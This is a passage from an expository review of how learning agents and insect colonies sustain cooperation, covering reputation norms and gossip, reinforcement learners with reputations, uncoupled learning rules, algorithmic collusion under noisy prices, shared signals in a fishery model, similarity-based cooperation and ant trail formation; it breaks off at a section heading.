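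Under Stern Judging, one of the eight norms, a donor is good if they help a good recipient or refuse a bad one, and bad otherwise. If Ada thinks Dora is good, Ben thinks she is bad, and both see Carl refuse to help her, Ada will rate Carl bad and Ben will rate him good. If Carl had helped Dora, their ratings would have been reversed. Either way, Ada and Ben now disagree about Carl too, although they both saw exactly what he did and apply the same norm.

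A short calculation shows where this leads. Let $d$ be the chance that two observers disagree about a randomly chosen member, and suppose that each misreads 5 per cent of decisions. The chance that exactly one of them misreads a given decision is $e = 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$. They disagree about the donor if they disagreed about the recipient and this did not happen, or if they agreed about the recipient and it did:

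$$d_{\text{new}} = d(1-e) + (1-d)e$$

This settles at $d = \tfrac{1}{2}$ for any error rate above zero, which is how often two observers would disagree if they tossed coins. A lower error rate only delays this. At 5 per cent, two observers who start in full agreement disagree about 44 per cent of members after ten updates. In simulations with the same error rate, Hilbe and colleagues found that players who used Stern Judging ended up assigning random reputations. Under another of the eight norms, Judging, players came to see everyone as bad.

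Four of the eight norms, including Stern Judging, had a further weakness. They rate a bad player as good for defecting against another bad player, so defectors could earn good reputations by defecting against one another. In the simulations, players who used these norms rated between 31 and 50 per cent of the unconditional defectors as good.

Hilbe and colleagues then let players imitate those who earned more, with a benefit five times the cost. In each test, players could follow the norm being tested, always cooperate or always defect. Five of the eight norms sustained no cooperation. Only Consistent Standing prevailed. Players used it 89 per cent of the time, but the cooperation rate with it rarely exceeded 65 per cent.

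A simpler norm can do better when judgements are private. Under Image Score, observers judge a donor only by what it did, so disagreement about the recipient cannot cause disagreement about the donor, and $d$ stays at $e$, or 9.5 per cent in the example. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* reports simulations with private judgements and error rates of 3 per cent. Unconditional defectors stayed below half the population in 72 per cent of trials under Image Score and in 9 per cent under Stern Judging.

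Misread sightings may do more harm than missing ones. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* replaces the good and bad labels with a continuous scale. In that model, seeing only some of the interactions mainly changes how the group converges and does not change the overall conclusion about cooperation.

Gossip can reduce disagreement between private opinions, because an agent that copies another's opinion then agrees with it. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, modelled this process to calculate how much gossip a group needs for cooperation. Pires and colleagues use a formula from this line of work in which gossip multiplies disagreement by $e^{-T}$, where $T$ is the duration of gossip scaled to the size of the population. A scaled duration of 1 leaves 37 per cent of the original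 disagreement, and a scaled duration of 3 leaves 5 per cent.

Gossip stops disagreement from building up, so it does not have to remove all of it. If Ada, Ben and the others gossip for a duration of 1 after every update, disagreement under Stern Judging settles at about 5 per cent instead of 50. At a duration of 0.1, it settles at about 32 per cent. These figures assume accurate gossip, because a rumour that starts from a misread sighting also creates agreement, but on the wrong label.

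According to Lab Manager, Kawakatsu, Plotkin and their colleagues later showed that cooperation also persists if observers look at several of a person's actions and forgive some bad ones, a rule they call "look twice, forgive once". The rule reduces the need for gossip but requires more sightings of each individual.

### Learners that receive a ready-made norm

Most of these results come from evolutionary models, in which agents copy whoever does well. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether Q-learners, which learn only from their own payoffs, would also cooperate. At first they prevented disagreement about reputations by having a central observer label every agent under Stern Judging, with one label in a thousand wrong, and showing everyone the same labels. Ten agents met at random, 200 times an episode,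 and chose their moves based on the partner's label. Cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner a benefit $b$.

The learners mostly defected. With $b = 5$, they did hardly better than under a norm by which everyone counts as bad, whereas an evolutionary model with the learners' norm predicts about 70 per cent cooperation. Cooperation reached 40 per cent only with $b = 10$.

The labels were accurate, but the agents had not learnt to use them. A good label is valuable if others cooperate only with partners who have one. If the others defect against everyone, it brings no benefit, and an agent that cooperates to earn it loses 1 each time. Either pattern sustains itself once it is common. Reputation therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something closer to a coordination problem, in which each agent should use the labels if enough others do. As with the contagion rule, too few agents do so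 early in training.

Agents must also agree on what the labels mean. If everyone reverses them, helping "bad" partners and refusing "good" ones, Stern Judging rates them all bad and they all still help one another. But cooperation fails if some agents use the usual reading and others use the reversed one.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies, first replacing some of the learners with fixed agents that cooperate only with good partners. When these agents made up 20 per cent of the group, the learners reliably learned to cooperate and adopted the same rule. The fixed agents made a good reputation useful from the start and established which label meant "good".

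The other remedy changed each agent's reward to a weighted average of its actual payoff and the payoff it would get by playing against itself. With $b = 5$ and a weight of 0.6 on the actual payoff, an agent that always cooperates gives up 1 in each real game but would earn 4 against itself, where an agent that always defects would earn 0. Cooperation loses $0.6 \times 1$ and gains $0.4 \times 4$, a net gain of 1 whatever the partner does, so the new reward removes the dilemma. Yet cooperation reached only 75 per cent, because agents were sometimes split between the two readings of the labels. With both remedies together, 5 per cent of fixed agents were enough for at least 90 per cent cooperation.

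When the researchers removed the central observer, a random third agent judged each encounter and had to learn how to judge as well, though judging earned no reward. The learners settled on defection, which made the labels meaningless. Even when fixed agents made up half the group, the learners reached only 30 per cent cooperation. Adding the changed reward raised cooperation to 80 per cent. Three-quarters of the time, the group then settled on a norm that labels agents by their last move alone, as Image Score does. With Stern Judging, the learners would also have had to agree on each recipient's reputation.

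This contrasts with the Observer Model of Leung and colleagues, although both set-ups assign one random third agent to each game. In the Observer Model, that agent records a fact, such as "defected", that means the same to every agent. It keeps the record for its own use, so it doesn't rely on other agents' judgement. Agents can also choose their partners, which rewards a cooperative record even before many agents have learnt to retaliate. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these matters most.

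### Reputations that neighbours build together

Learners can develop a shared way of judging if their rewards depend on it. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. An agent has one policy for choosing a move and another for rating its neighbours between 0 and 1. It sees its own reputation, its neighbours' reputations and their moves, and nothing beyond that when it acts. The average of its neighbours' ratings feeds into its reputation $P$, and its reward for a round is

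$$r = \beta\, r_{\text{env}} + (1-\beta)\, P\, r_{\text{env}}$$

where $r_{\text{env}}$ is the payoff from its four games and $\beta$ sets how much of this payoff is safe from a bad reputation. Suppose that $\beta$ is one half, mutual cooperation pays 1 and defecting against a cooperator pays 1.3. Surrounded by cooperators, a cooperator collects 4 and a defector 5.2. In the experiments, defectors had reputations below 0.1, and cooperators had about 0.75 even when temptation was high. With reputations of 0.75 and 0.1, the cooperator's reward is 3.5 and the defector's 2.86, so cooperating becomes the better choice.

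Each agent trains its rating policy on its own payoffs, taking into account how its ratings change what its neighbours later learn. Training also penalises ratings that differ from those others give the same agent, which Ren and colleagues compare to gossip. A penalty weight of 0.2 relative to the payoffs gave the most cooperation. Under a strong temptation to defect, a weight of 1 gave the least, so putting too much value on agreement can reduce cooperation.

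The agents cooperated in 98 per cent of cases when the payoff was 1.3 for defecting against a cooperator and −0.3 for the exploited cooperator. By comparison, agents that saw only their neighbours' past moves never cooperated. Agents that saw reputations but received their plain payoffs cooperated in 95 per cent of cases in a milder dilemma, with payoffs of 1.1 and −0.1, but never in the harder one. Reputations as information alone were therefore enough only when there was little to gain by defecting.

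Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, use reputation differently. They place 10,000 Q-learners on a grid. An agent's reputation rises by a fixed step when it cooperates and falls by the same step when it defects, so there is no norm to learn. Each agent sees only how many of its neighbours cooperated, but it learns from a blend of its own average payoff and its neighbours' average payoff. The blend gives more weight to the neighbours' payoff when their reputation is high.

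The condition for cooperation follows from the payoffs. Cooperating instead of defecting costs an agent $b$ per game on average and gives each neighbour $1+b$ in one of that neighbour's four games. With a weight $\rho$ on the neighbours, cooperation brings the higher reward when

$$\rho\,\frac{1+b}{4} > (1-\rho)\,b, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \rho > \frac{4b}{1+5b}$$

At $b = 0.3$ the average reputation nearby has to exceed 0.48, and at $b = 0.42$ it has to exceed 0.54. A cooperator can meet this condition inside a cluster but not alone among defectors. In the simulations, the whole population could reach full cooperation up to $b = 0.42$, and at somewhat higher values it switched abruptly to full defection. Near the switch, at $b = 0.47$, some random starts led to about 80 per cent cooperation and others to none, depending on whether a large enough cluster of cooperators survived the early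 losses.

The game's payoffs stay the same here, but each learner maximises a number that includes its neighbours' payoffs, so it has a stake in how well they do. Zhao and colleagues understate this when they describe reputation as information that changes how agents learn, with no direct incentive to cooperate. Each agent must also observe its neighbours' payoffs, which are harder to see than their moves.

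### Choosing a norm from a handful of sightings

If learners struggle to build a norm themselves, a central agent could pick one for them. Pires and colleagues have preliminary results on how much such an agent needs to see. Their agent oversees a population of 100 whose members always cooperate, always defect, or cooperate only with good partners, and who switch strategies by imitating those who do better. At every step, the agent sees a sample of interactions and chooses one of 16 norms for the whole population. The more the population cooperates, the higher the agent's reward.

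The best norm depends on the population's mixture of the three strategies. There are 5,151 possible mixtures, and a single sighting gives little information about which one is present. A member that helps a good recipient may be an unconditional cooperator or a discriminator, and one that refuses a bad recipient may be an unconditional defector or a discriminator. Mistakes aside, only helping a bad recipient or refusing a good one identifies a member's strategy, and those events may be rare.

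The researchers trained central agents that saw 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 interactions a step and tested them from every starting mixture of strategies. An agent that saw only one interaction could sustain cooperation from just a narrow set of starting mixtures, and it applied the same norm to large groups of mixtures that needed different ones. Cooperation generally rose with the number of interactions seen, though not always steadily, because finer distinctions also made the policy harder to learn. Even seeing 1,000 interactions did not help when the population consisted almost entirely of unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, because no norm can work when hardly anyone acts on reputations.

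Gossip was unlimited in these tests, so the members always agreed on everyone's reputation, and only the central agent's view was restricted. The central agent received four proportions, which showed how often donors helped or refused good and bad recipients but not who had done what.

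## Can agents cooperate on a signal that names no one?

Sightings and reputations are of little use to an agent that can't tell its partners apart, because they are about particular agents. It still knows its own actions and rewards, and it may also see a signal that reaches the whole group, such as a market price or the time of day.

### Learning from one's own reward alone

In *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, Talebi (2013) calls a learning rule uncoupled if each agent knows its own payoff table and sees everyone's moves, but knows nothing about the others' payoffs. Under a completely uncoupled rule, an agent uses only its own past actions and the payoffs they brought. It need not know the payoff table, how many other agents there are, or even that there are any.

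The economist Peyton Young published one such rule, trial-and-error learning, in 2009. Each agent keeps a benchmark, which is an action and the payoff it expects from that action. It also has one of four moods:

- A content agent repeats its benchmark action but occasionally tries another, which it adopts if the payoff is higher.
- An agent becomes watchful if its payoff drops although it did not experiment. If the payoff is still down in the next round, the agent becomes discontent.
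- An agent becomes hopeful if its payoff rises although it did not experiment. If the rise lasts another round, the agent is content again and expects the higher payoff from then on.
- A discontent agent picks an action at random in every round. It may settle on the one it has just tried, and the better the payoff, the likelier it is to do so.

In the tunnel, suppose that both robots are content to pull in and earn nothing. In some round, one of them tries driving on, and both earn 1. That robot keeps driving on. Its partner becomes hopeful, earns 1 again in the next round, and from then on expects 1 for pulling in. The robots have divided the roles based on their own payoffs. A single later experiment does little harm. If the driver tries pulling in, both earn 0, the driver goes back to driving on, and its partner is watchful for one round until its payoff recovers.

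Young proved that agents using this rule play an equilibrium in almost every round if they experiment rarely enough. The game must have an equilibrium in which each agent sticks to one action, and any subgroup of agents must be able to change the payoff of someone outside it, a condition called interdependence. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, altered the rule so that an agent accepts a better action with a probability that rises with the gain. If a game has several such equilibria, agents using the altered rule mostly play the one with the highest total payoff. They still leave it from time to time, and Pradelski and Young cite a proof that no completely uncoupled rule with finite memory can avoid this in every game.

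In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so agents using this rule mostly defect. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) found a rule that leads agents to the outcome with the highest total payoff, whether or not that outcome is an equilibrium. The rule has only two moods, content and discontent. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a small number $\varepsilon$ sets how rarely agents experiment. If a content agent's payoff changes for any reason, it stays content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, where $u$ is the new payoff, and otherwise becomes discontent. A discontent agent acts at random and becomes content with the same probability. The paper applies the rule to a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs below.

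| Moves | Payoffs | Chance that two discontent agents both settle on these moves | At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1/2, 1/2 | $\varepsilon^{1/2} \times \varepsilon^{1/2} = \varepsilon$ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both defect | 1/3, 1/3 | $\varepsilon^{2/3} \times \varepsilon^{2/3} = \varepsilon^{4/3}$ | 1 in 10,000 |
| One defects | 2/3, 0 | $\varepsilon^{1/3} \times \varepsilon^{1} = \varepsilon^{4/3}$ | 1 in 10,000 |

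Once both agents are content, they repeat their moves until one of them experiments, and experiments are equally rare whatever the moves are. Agents therefore spend most of their time in the pattern that is easiest to settle on, mutual cooperation. Exploitation rarely lasts, because if one agent tries defecting, its partner's payoff drops to 0, and the partner almost certainly becomes discontent and starts acting at random. This disrupts the defector's payoff too, and both have to search again.

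The rule is very slow. Each content agent experiments with probability $\varepsilon^c$ per round, where $c$ must be larger than the number of agents. With two agents and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, each experiments in less than one round in a million, so a bad pattern can last half a million rounds or more. In a group of 30 where everyone earns 1/2 under full cooperation, the chance that all settle on it is about $\varepsilon^{15}$, or $10^{-45}$ for the same $\varepsilon$. A larger $\varepsilon$ speeds up the search but makes the best pattern less strongly favored. Talebi reports that a related rule, in which agents redraw their strategy at random when another action would have earned them more, takes a time that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

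The guarantee of Marden and colleagues also assumes that every agent follows the rule, even though the rule doesn't have agents look for their own best actions. They have in mind machines such as the turbines of a wind farm, where each turbine affects the wind that reaches the others. An operator who wants the most total power can install the same rule in all of them. The rule then helps the turbines find actions that serve a goal the operator has already chosen.

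Sharing very little information can remove part of the delay. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026), agents try random actions in phases. After each phase, every agent broadcasts a single bit, "content" or "discontent", and is more likely to send "content" if its payoff was high. Each agent then commits to the action it played most often when everyone was content. The shortfall from the best outcome grows only with the logarithm of time, apart from a constant loss per round from experimenting. An agent needs to know only whether all the bits were "content", so a single shared signal, such as a lamp, would be enough. But the agents still have to find a good combination of actions by chance, which is unlikely in a large group.

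### A price that everyone sees

Green and Porter published the standard economic model of agents that watch a group-level signal in 1984. Several firms sell the same product, and each decides in every period how much to produce. The more they produce in total, the lower the price. Each firm sees the price but not the others' output, which it can't infer exactly because demand varies at random. Together the firms would earn most by limiting production, but each could earn more by producing extra while the others hold back. This is a social dilemma for the firms, although their customers pay higher prices if the firms solve it.

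In Green and Porter's solution, firms keep output low as long as the price stays above a threshold. If it falls below, they start a price war, in which they all produce more for a while, and then return to low output. Weak demand sets off price wars even when nobody has cheated. The firms cannot excuse such cases, because a cheat could then blame every low price on demand.

In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether Q-learners find such a strategy by themselves. Two firms each choose one of 15 output levels between 70 and 105. The price is either 290 or 310, with equal probability, minus their total output. Production is free, so profit is price times output. If both firms produce 75, each earns 11,250 on average. In the equilibrium of a single period, each produces 100 and earns 10,000 on average. A firm that produces 105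 while its rival produces 75 earns an average of 12,600.

Each firm observes only the last price. If both have been producing 75 and the price is 140, demand may have been low, or it may have been high while the rival produced 95. Prices at the extremes reveal cheating, but those in the middle do not.

The learners used a discount factor of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.15. They chose entirely at random at first and explored less over time, and after a million periods about 2 per cent of their choices were random. A run ended when neither firm's best action in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues averaged the profit gain over 1,000 runs, where 0 per cent is the profit at the single-period equilibrium and 100 per cent is the profit under perfect collusion.

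| What each firm sees | Constant demand | Two demand levels | Five demand levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' last outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| The last price | 89.6% | 76.3% | 71.9% |

With two demand levels, random demand lowers profits a little even when firms see each other's output, and the noisy price lowers their profit gain by about another 9 points. With five demand levels, from 250 to 350, and a wider choice of outputs, firms that see each other's output do no worse than under constant demand, and the noisy price lowers the profit gain by about 18 points. Even then, the firms keep more than two-thirds of the possible gain.

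The strategy they learn differs from Green and Porter's in how a price war ends. A firm that remembers only the last price can't count how long a war has lasted, and with a simple threshold the war would never end, because the war keeps the price low. Instead, the learners produce more the lower the last price was. After a sharp fall, they raise output a lot. The price then recovers slightly, they respond less strongly, and over several periods output returns to its earlier level. To check that this was a punishment, the researchers forced one trained firm to raise its output for one period. The other firm raised its output in response, and both gradually went back.

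Scaling this up to a swarm is harder than you might expect from the profit figures. With two firms, a suspiciously low price must come from the other firm. Suppose instead that 1,000 agents see only how many of them cooperated, and each defects by accident 2.5 per cent of the time. About 25 agents then defect by accident in each round, and this number typically varies by about five. One deliberate defector adds one. The group would have to average the count over about 100 rounds to detect that defector with any confidence, and the punishment would then fall on everyone.

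### When a blurred view helps

With constant demand, the firms colluded more when they saw only the price than when they saw both outputs. Calvano and colleagues offer two explanations. A firm that sees only the price has 555 entries in its value table instead of 3,375, so it tries each more often. Simpler strategies may also be easier to coordinate.

Barfuss and Mann found a similar benefit for agents that only partially observe their environment. They derived equations for how such agents learn on average. In some environments the agents learned better outcomes faster than fully informed ones, and in one type they overcame a social dilemma. To do so, they often had to explore more and give less weight to future rewards. In other cases partial observation did harm by drastically slowing learning or making it cycle without settling.

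In an invented example, agents can escape a dilemma because they can't tell two games apart. Chance decides which game a pair plays at each meeting. One is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and its partner 0. Defecting therefore earns 1 more whatever the partner does. In the other game, cooperating earns 2 more whatever the partner does. Agents that can tell the games apart defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earn 1 each. Agents that can't must choose the same action in both. If the games are equally common, cooperating earns half a point more on average, so these agents always cooperate and earn 3 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the second game comes up less than a third of the time, defecting earns more on average, so they defect in both games, even though cooperating would earn more in the second.

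### Taking turns by an arbitrary signal

A price depends on what the agents do. A clock does not, and yet it can help them. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, simulated a fishery with up to 64 agents. In every step, each agent chooses an effort $e$ between 0 and 1. If the current stock of fish is $s$ and the stock of an unfished sea would settle at $S$, the agent normally catches $e\,s/2S$. The remaining fish $x$ then grow to

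$$x \, e^{\,1 - x/S}$$

where the $e$ in this formula is the mathematical constant. Agents keep their own catch, but everyone bears the cost of a smaller stock. Each agent sees only its own last effort and last catch, and never the stock or the other agents.

The researchers then added a signal unrelated to the fish, a number that counted up from 1 to the number of agents and then started again. Across environments where fish ranged from very scarce to plentiful, the signal raised the agents' total catch by 258 per cent on average and by 3,306 per cent in the best case. The range of environments in which the fish survived also grew by 46 per cent on average.

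In a group of four without the signal, every agent fished in every step, at about 40 per cent effort. When the agents all saw the same number from 1 to 4, agents 1 and 3 fished on odd numbers and agents 2 and 4 fished on even ones. The shared number lets agents take turns, because some can learn to fish on odd numbers and others can learn to fit around them. Without it, their choices are uncorrelated, so agents that rest some of the time will sometimes all fish at once. The number also makes learning easier, because an agent that meets the same group of fishers whenever the number is 3 faces steadier conditions.

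The signal also allows the group to rest together. Danassis and colleagues proved that an owner who controlled the whole fleet would earn most by switching between full effort and none. Agents can hardly do this together without a common clock. When two agents had a signal with three values, they took turns fishing on two of them and both rested on the third, which gave the fish time to recover. The number of values doesn't have to match the number of agents. With 32 agents, signals with between 16 and 48 values all raised the total catch, by 255 to 474 per cent on average, and the signal with the most values did best.

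The signal's benefit was below 10 per cent where fish were plentiful. Larger groups needed a fish stock nearly big enough to survive everyone fishing at full effort. With 80 per cent of the stock needed to survive that, 64 agents found no sustainable strategy, even with the signal. The researchers also tried a different learning algorithm, which failed in every environment with or without the signal.

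Like the lamp in the tunnel, a clock should not be able to solve a social dilemma. Whether the fishery is one depends on the size of the group. With four agents and scarce fish, a single agent at full effort can take almost a third of the stock in one step, so it has good reason to hold back for its own sake. With 64 agents, it has much less reason to. In the scarcest fishery where 64 agents survived, the stock dies out if everyone fishes at full effort, but settles at about 87 per cent of its natural level if everyone fishes at half effort. If one agent then doubles its effort, the stock falls by less than 1 per cent and that agent's catch almost doubles. The clock does not remove this temptation. The agents had not given in to it by the end of training, which lasted at most 5,000 episodes, but Danassis and colleagues did not test whether a single agent could learn to exploit the others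 if the others' policies were fixed. The signal clearly helped the agents to coordinate, but it's less clear that it gave them a lasting reason to hold back.

### A score for similarity

A signal that depends on an agent's own policy can change that agent's incentives, which a clock can't do. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Before they move, each sees a single number that measures how different their policies are. An agent can't tell from this number who its partner is or what the partner has done before.

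With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, suppose that each agent's policy is a threshold $\theta$. The agent cooperates if the number it sees is at most $\theta$ and defects otherwise. The number is the true difference between the thresholds plus some noise:

$$|\theta_1 - \theta_2| + Z$$

Here $Z$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, the difference is zero and $Z$ never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate and earn 3.

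Suppose the first agent's designer lowers its threshold by $x$, where $x$ is at most one half, to make it defect more often. Both agents then see $x + Z$.

1. The first agent cooperates if $x + Z \le 1 - x$, which has probability $1 - 2x$. It therefore defects with probability $2x$.
2. Its partner cooperates if $x + Z \le 1$, which has probability $1 - x$.
3. In this game, an agent earns 3 whenever its partner cooperates and a further 1 whenever it defects itself. The first agent therefore earns $3(1-x) + 2x = 3 - x$ on average.

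Cheating lowers the agent's payoff by $x$, because the change in its policy also changes the number that its partner sees. A larger cut lowers the payoff further, and raising the threshold above 1 also loses the agent some of its partner's cooperation without letting it defect more. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a game that the agents play only once. But if the payoff for mutual cooperation were $g$ instead of 3, and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were $g+1$, an agent that cheated would get $g - (g-2)x$, which is more than $g$ when $g$ is below 2.

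This gives agents a reason to cooperate, but it requires a score that they can't fake. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator might supply it, or that agents might see that their policies come from the same code. The score also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach, because two agents that never cooperate are in equilibrium, and so are two that share any threshold between 0 and 1.

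Learners have trouble finding the cooperative equilibria. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex version of the game, in which full cooperation pays −1 and full defection −5. The networks took turns adapting to each other. In all 26 runs from random starting points, they ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar agents is worthwhile if the partner does the same, but a randomly initialised partner does not. The researchers then added a pretraining stage, in which each network learned to do well against both an exact copy of itself and random opponents. This taught it to cooperate with the copy and defect against the others. After pretraining, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully at first but lost some of that cooperation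 as they adapted to each other.

### Have the agents only failed to learn to defect?

Agents that see very little may cooperate because they have a reason to, or because they have never discovered that defecting pays. Researchers who study pricing algorithms call collusion genuine if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains it, and spurious if the algorithms have merely missed a profitable deviation. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that apparent collusion among Q-learners comes from imperfect exploration.

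Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that this can happen. In one version of their model, firms start with a value of zero for every price, choose at random while favouring prices with higher values, and stop experimenting after a fixed time. In the first round every price is equally likely, so two firms with ten possible prices each will both pick a given high price one time in a hundred. Its value then rises above zero, which makes both firms more likely to choose it in the next round. If chance keeps them at that price until experimenting stops, they stay there permanently, because they have never found out what undercutting would earn. The probability of this is above zero, and the paper gives a lower bound for it. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so where the firms end up depends on luck during exploration.

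Exploration that never stops can produce a different artefact, which Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. Suppose two Q-learners without memory both cooperate until one tries defecting and gets a higher reward. Soon both defect, and their estimates of the value of defecting fall. Neither updates its estimate for cooperating while both defect, so that estimate stays at its old level. When the estimate for defecting drops below it, both switch back to cooperating at about the same time, and the cycle starts again. The agents cooperate much of the time only because the errors in their estimates are synchronized.

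Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, examined what happens when payoffs also vary by chance. If each agent has its own random gains and losses (private noise), the agents' estimates drift apart, and they have more trouble returning to cooperation together after mutual defection. For these learners, shocks that hit both agents at once (public noise) do less damage, even though neither agent knows which kind of noise it faces.

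The objection applies to some experiments more than others. In the study by Calvano and colleagues, firms responded when the researchers forced a deviation, which they would have had no reason to do if they had merely missed the benefits of cheating. For the collusion to be genuine, the punishment must also cost the cheating firm more than it gained by cheating. The fishery experiment has no comparable test, and agents in large groups there have an obvious temptation to cheat that they may simply not have found. With the similarity score, the cooperative equilibrium exists in theory but is hard to reach.

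Theorists have also shown that genuine cooperation can survive learning. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) studied independent Q-learners that remember a fixed number of past rounds. They proved that learners whose Q-tables start close enough to those of a strict equilibrium, in which any agent that changes its strategy alone earns less, keep playing that equilibrium with high probability. If agents are patient enough, nearly every outcome that the folk theorem allows can be approximated by such an equilibrium. Their framework also covers agents that see only a noisy public signal. However, the theorem applies only to learners that start near an equilibrium, and constant mutual defection is a strict equilibrium too, so it does not predict which equilibrium learners will reach from a random start.

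According to Chica and colleagues, Bertrand and co-authors proved in 2025 that a Q-learner playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against itself can learn to cooperate if its initial estimates are optimistic enough. It learns to repeat a move that went well and change one that went badly. Dolgopolov found in 2024 that agents with no memory and one common form of exploration must learn fast enough for cooperation to survive as they gradually stop exploring. Possnig found that firms using a different learning method can reach a collusive equilibrium if they have information beyond the last market price.

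Compte asked whether agents would choose to be learners that cooperate. In his model, each player adds a fixed bonus to one action before comparing the values it has learned, and picks the bonus size that earns it the most in the long run. Players often do best with a bonus for cooperating, because it makes spells of mutual defection shorter and rarer. In his simulations, this sustained about as much cooperation with random payoffs as with fixed ones, even when the random part was private. The bonus has to be moderate, because if it is so large that a player always cooperates, an ordinary Q-learner with no bonus eventually learns that defecting against that player earns more.

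## How do ants and bees decide together, and does the colony learn?

Ants and bees settle on a shared path, food source or nest site although each insect knows very little about what its nestmates are doing. An ant on a trail smells how much pheromone, a scent ants leave on the ground, is just ahead of it. A bee looking for a nest site follows the first dance it comes across. These cues don't identify individuals, and the insects don't need a table of values like a Q-learner's. Yet the group often chooses well, and in a simple model of bees, the swarm's choices provably change just as a single learning agent's would.

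### Traces that guide the next worker

The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term stigmergy in 1959 to describe how termites build. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella (1999), in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, quote his definition, the "stimulation of the workers by the very performances they have achieved". Termites start a new nest by dropping pellets of earth at random. Where enough pellets land close together, they stimulate other termites to add more, and the piles grow into pillars, arches and eventually a whole nest. A termite needs no plan or knowledge of the other builders, because the state of the pile is enough to trigger its next action.

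Such a trace physically changes a place, and only an insect that goes there can perceive it. This limits what each insect knows, but it puts the information where a worker can use it.

Traces also work better in larger groups, as Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues explained in 1997 with termites of the genus *Macrotermes*. These termites mix a pheromone into their pellets, and the scent fades. If there are many builders, the next one arrives while the pile still smells, so the pile grows. If there are too few, the scent disappears between visits and the pellets stay scattered, even though the termites follow the same rule. A larger group shortens the wait because any member can respond to a trace, whereas direct reciprocity requires meeting a particular partner again, which takes longer in a larger group.

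### Ants on a bridge

The best-known experiments on stigmergy in ants used a bridge with two branches between a nest and a food source. Deneubourg, Aron and Goss (1990), in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, made the branches equally long. Argentine ants lay pheromone as they walk and tend to follow it. At first the ants used both branches about equally, with some swings back and forth, but within about half an hour most of them were using the same branch. Each branch became the main route in about half the trials.

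In the model that the researchers fitted to these results, the pheromone on a branch is proportional to the number of ants that have used it. They ignored evaporation, which is reasonable for a trial that lasts about an hour. If $U$ ants have used the upper branch and $L$ the lower one, the next ant takes the upper branch with probability

$$P_U = \frac{(U+k)^h}{(U+k)^h + (L+k)^h}$$

The constant $k$ sets how attractive an unmarked branch is, so early marks make little difference when $k$ is large. The exponent $h$ sets how strongly ants favour the branch with more pheromone. Simulations matched the real ants when $k$ was about 20 and $h$ was about 2.

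If 30 ants have used the upper branch and 10 the lower one, the upper branch scores $(30+20)^2 = 2{,}500$ and the lower one $(10+20)^2 = 900$. The next ant therefore takes the upper branch with probability $2{,}500/3{,}400$, or about 74 per cent. The table shows how this probability depends on traffic.

| Ants so far on the upper and lower branch | Upper branch's share so far | Chance that the next ant takes it |
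|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 52% |
| 30 and 10 | 75% | 74% |
| 60 and 20 | 75% | 80% |
| 300 and 100 | 75% | 88% |

Early on, one ant's mark hardly affects the next ant. Later, the same three-to-one lead attracts more than three-quarters of the newcomers, so the lead grows. The formula implies that a small lead starts to grow as a share of the traffic once more than $2k/(h-1)$ ants have crossed, which is 40 ants here. With $h = 1$ this never happens, because the next ant's chance of taking the leading branch is always below that branch's share so far, and the colony would keep using both branches.

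The equal bridge is a coordination problem in which both choices are equally good and chance decides between them. Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, made one branch longer than the other, and the colonies then mostly chose the shorter one. This can happen without any ant comparing the branches. Suppose that 40 ants leave the nest together and split evenly between a short branch that takes one minute to cross and a long one that takes two. After one minute, 20 ants have reached the food, and the only marks at that end of the bridge are their own, on the short branch. When they turn back, the formula gives each of them a chance of $40^2/(40^2+20^2)$, or 80 per cent, of taking the short branch again. The ants on the long branch arrive a minute later, when the short branch already has more marks.

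Path length therefore affects the colony's choice through timing. Some ants also combine the shared trail with their own memory of where the nest or the food is. According to Bonabeau and colleagues, a *Lasius niger* ant in the middle of the long branch often notices that it is walking almost at right angles to the direction it needs, and turns round.

### The colony's rule and the ant's rule

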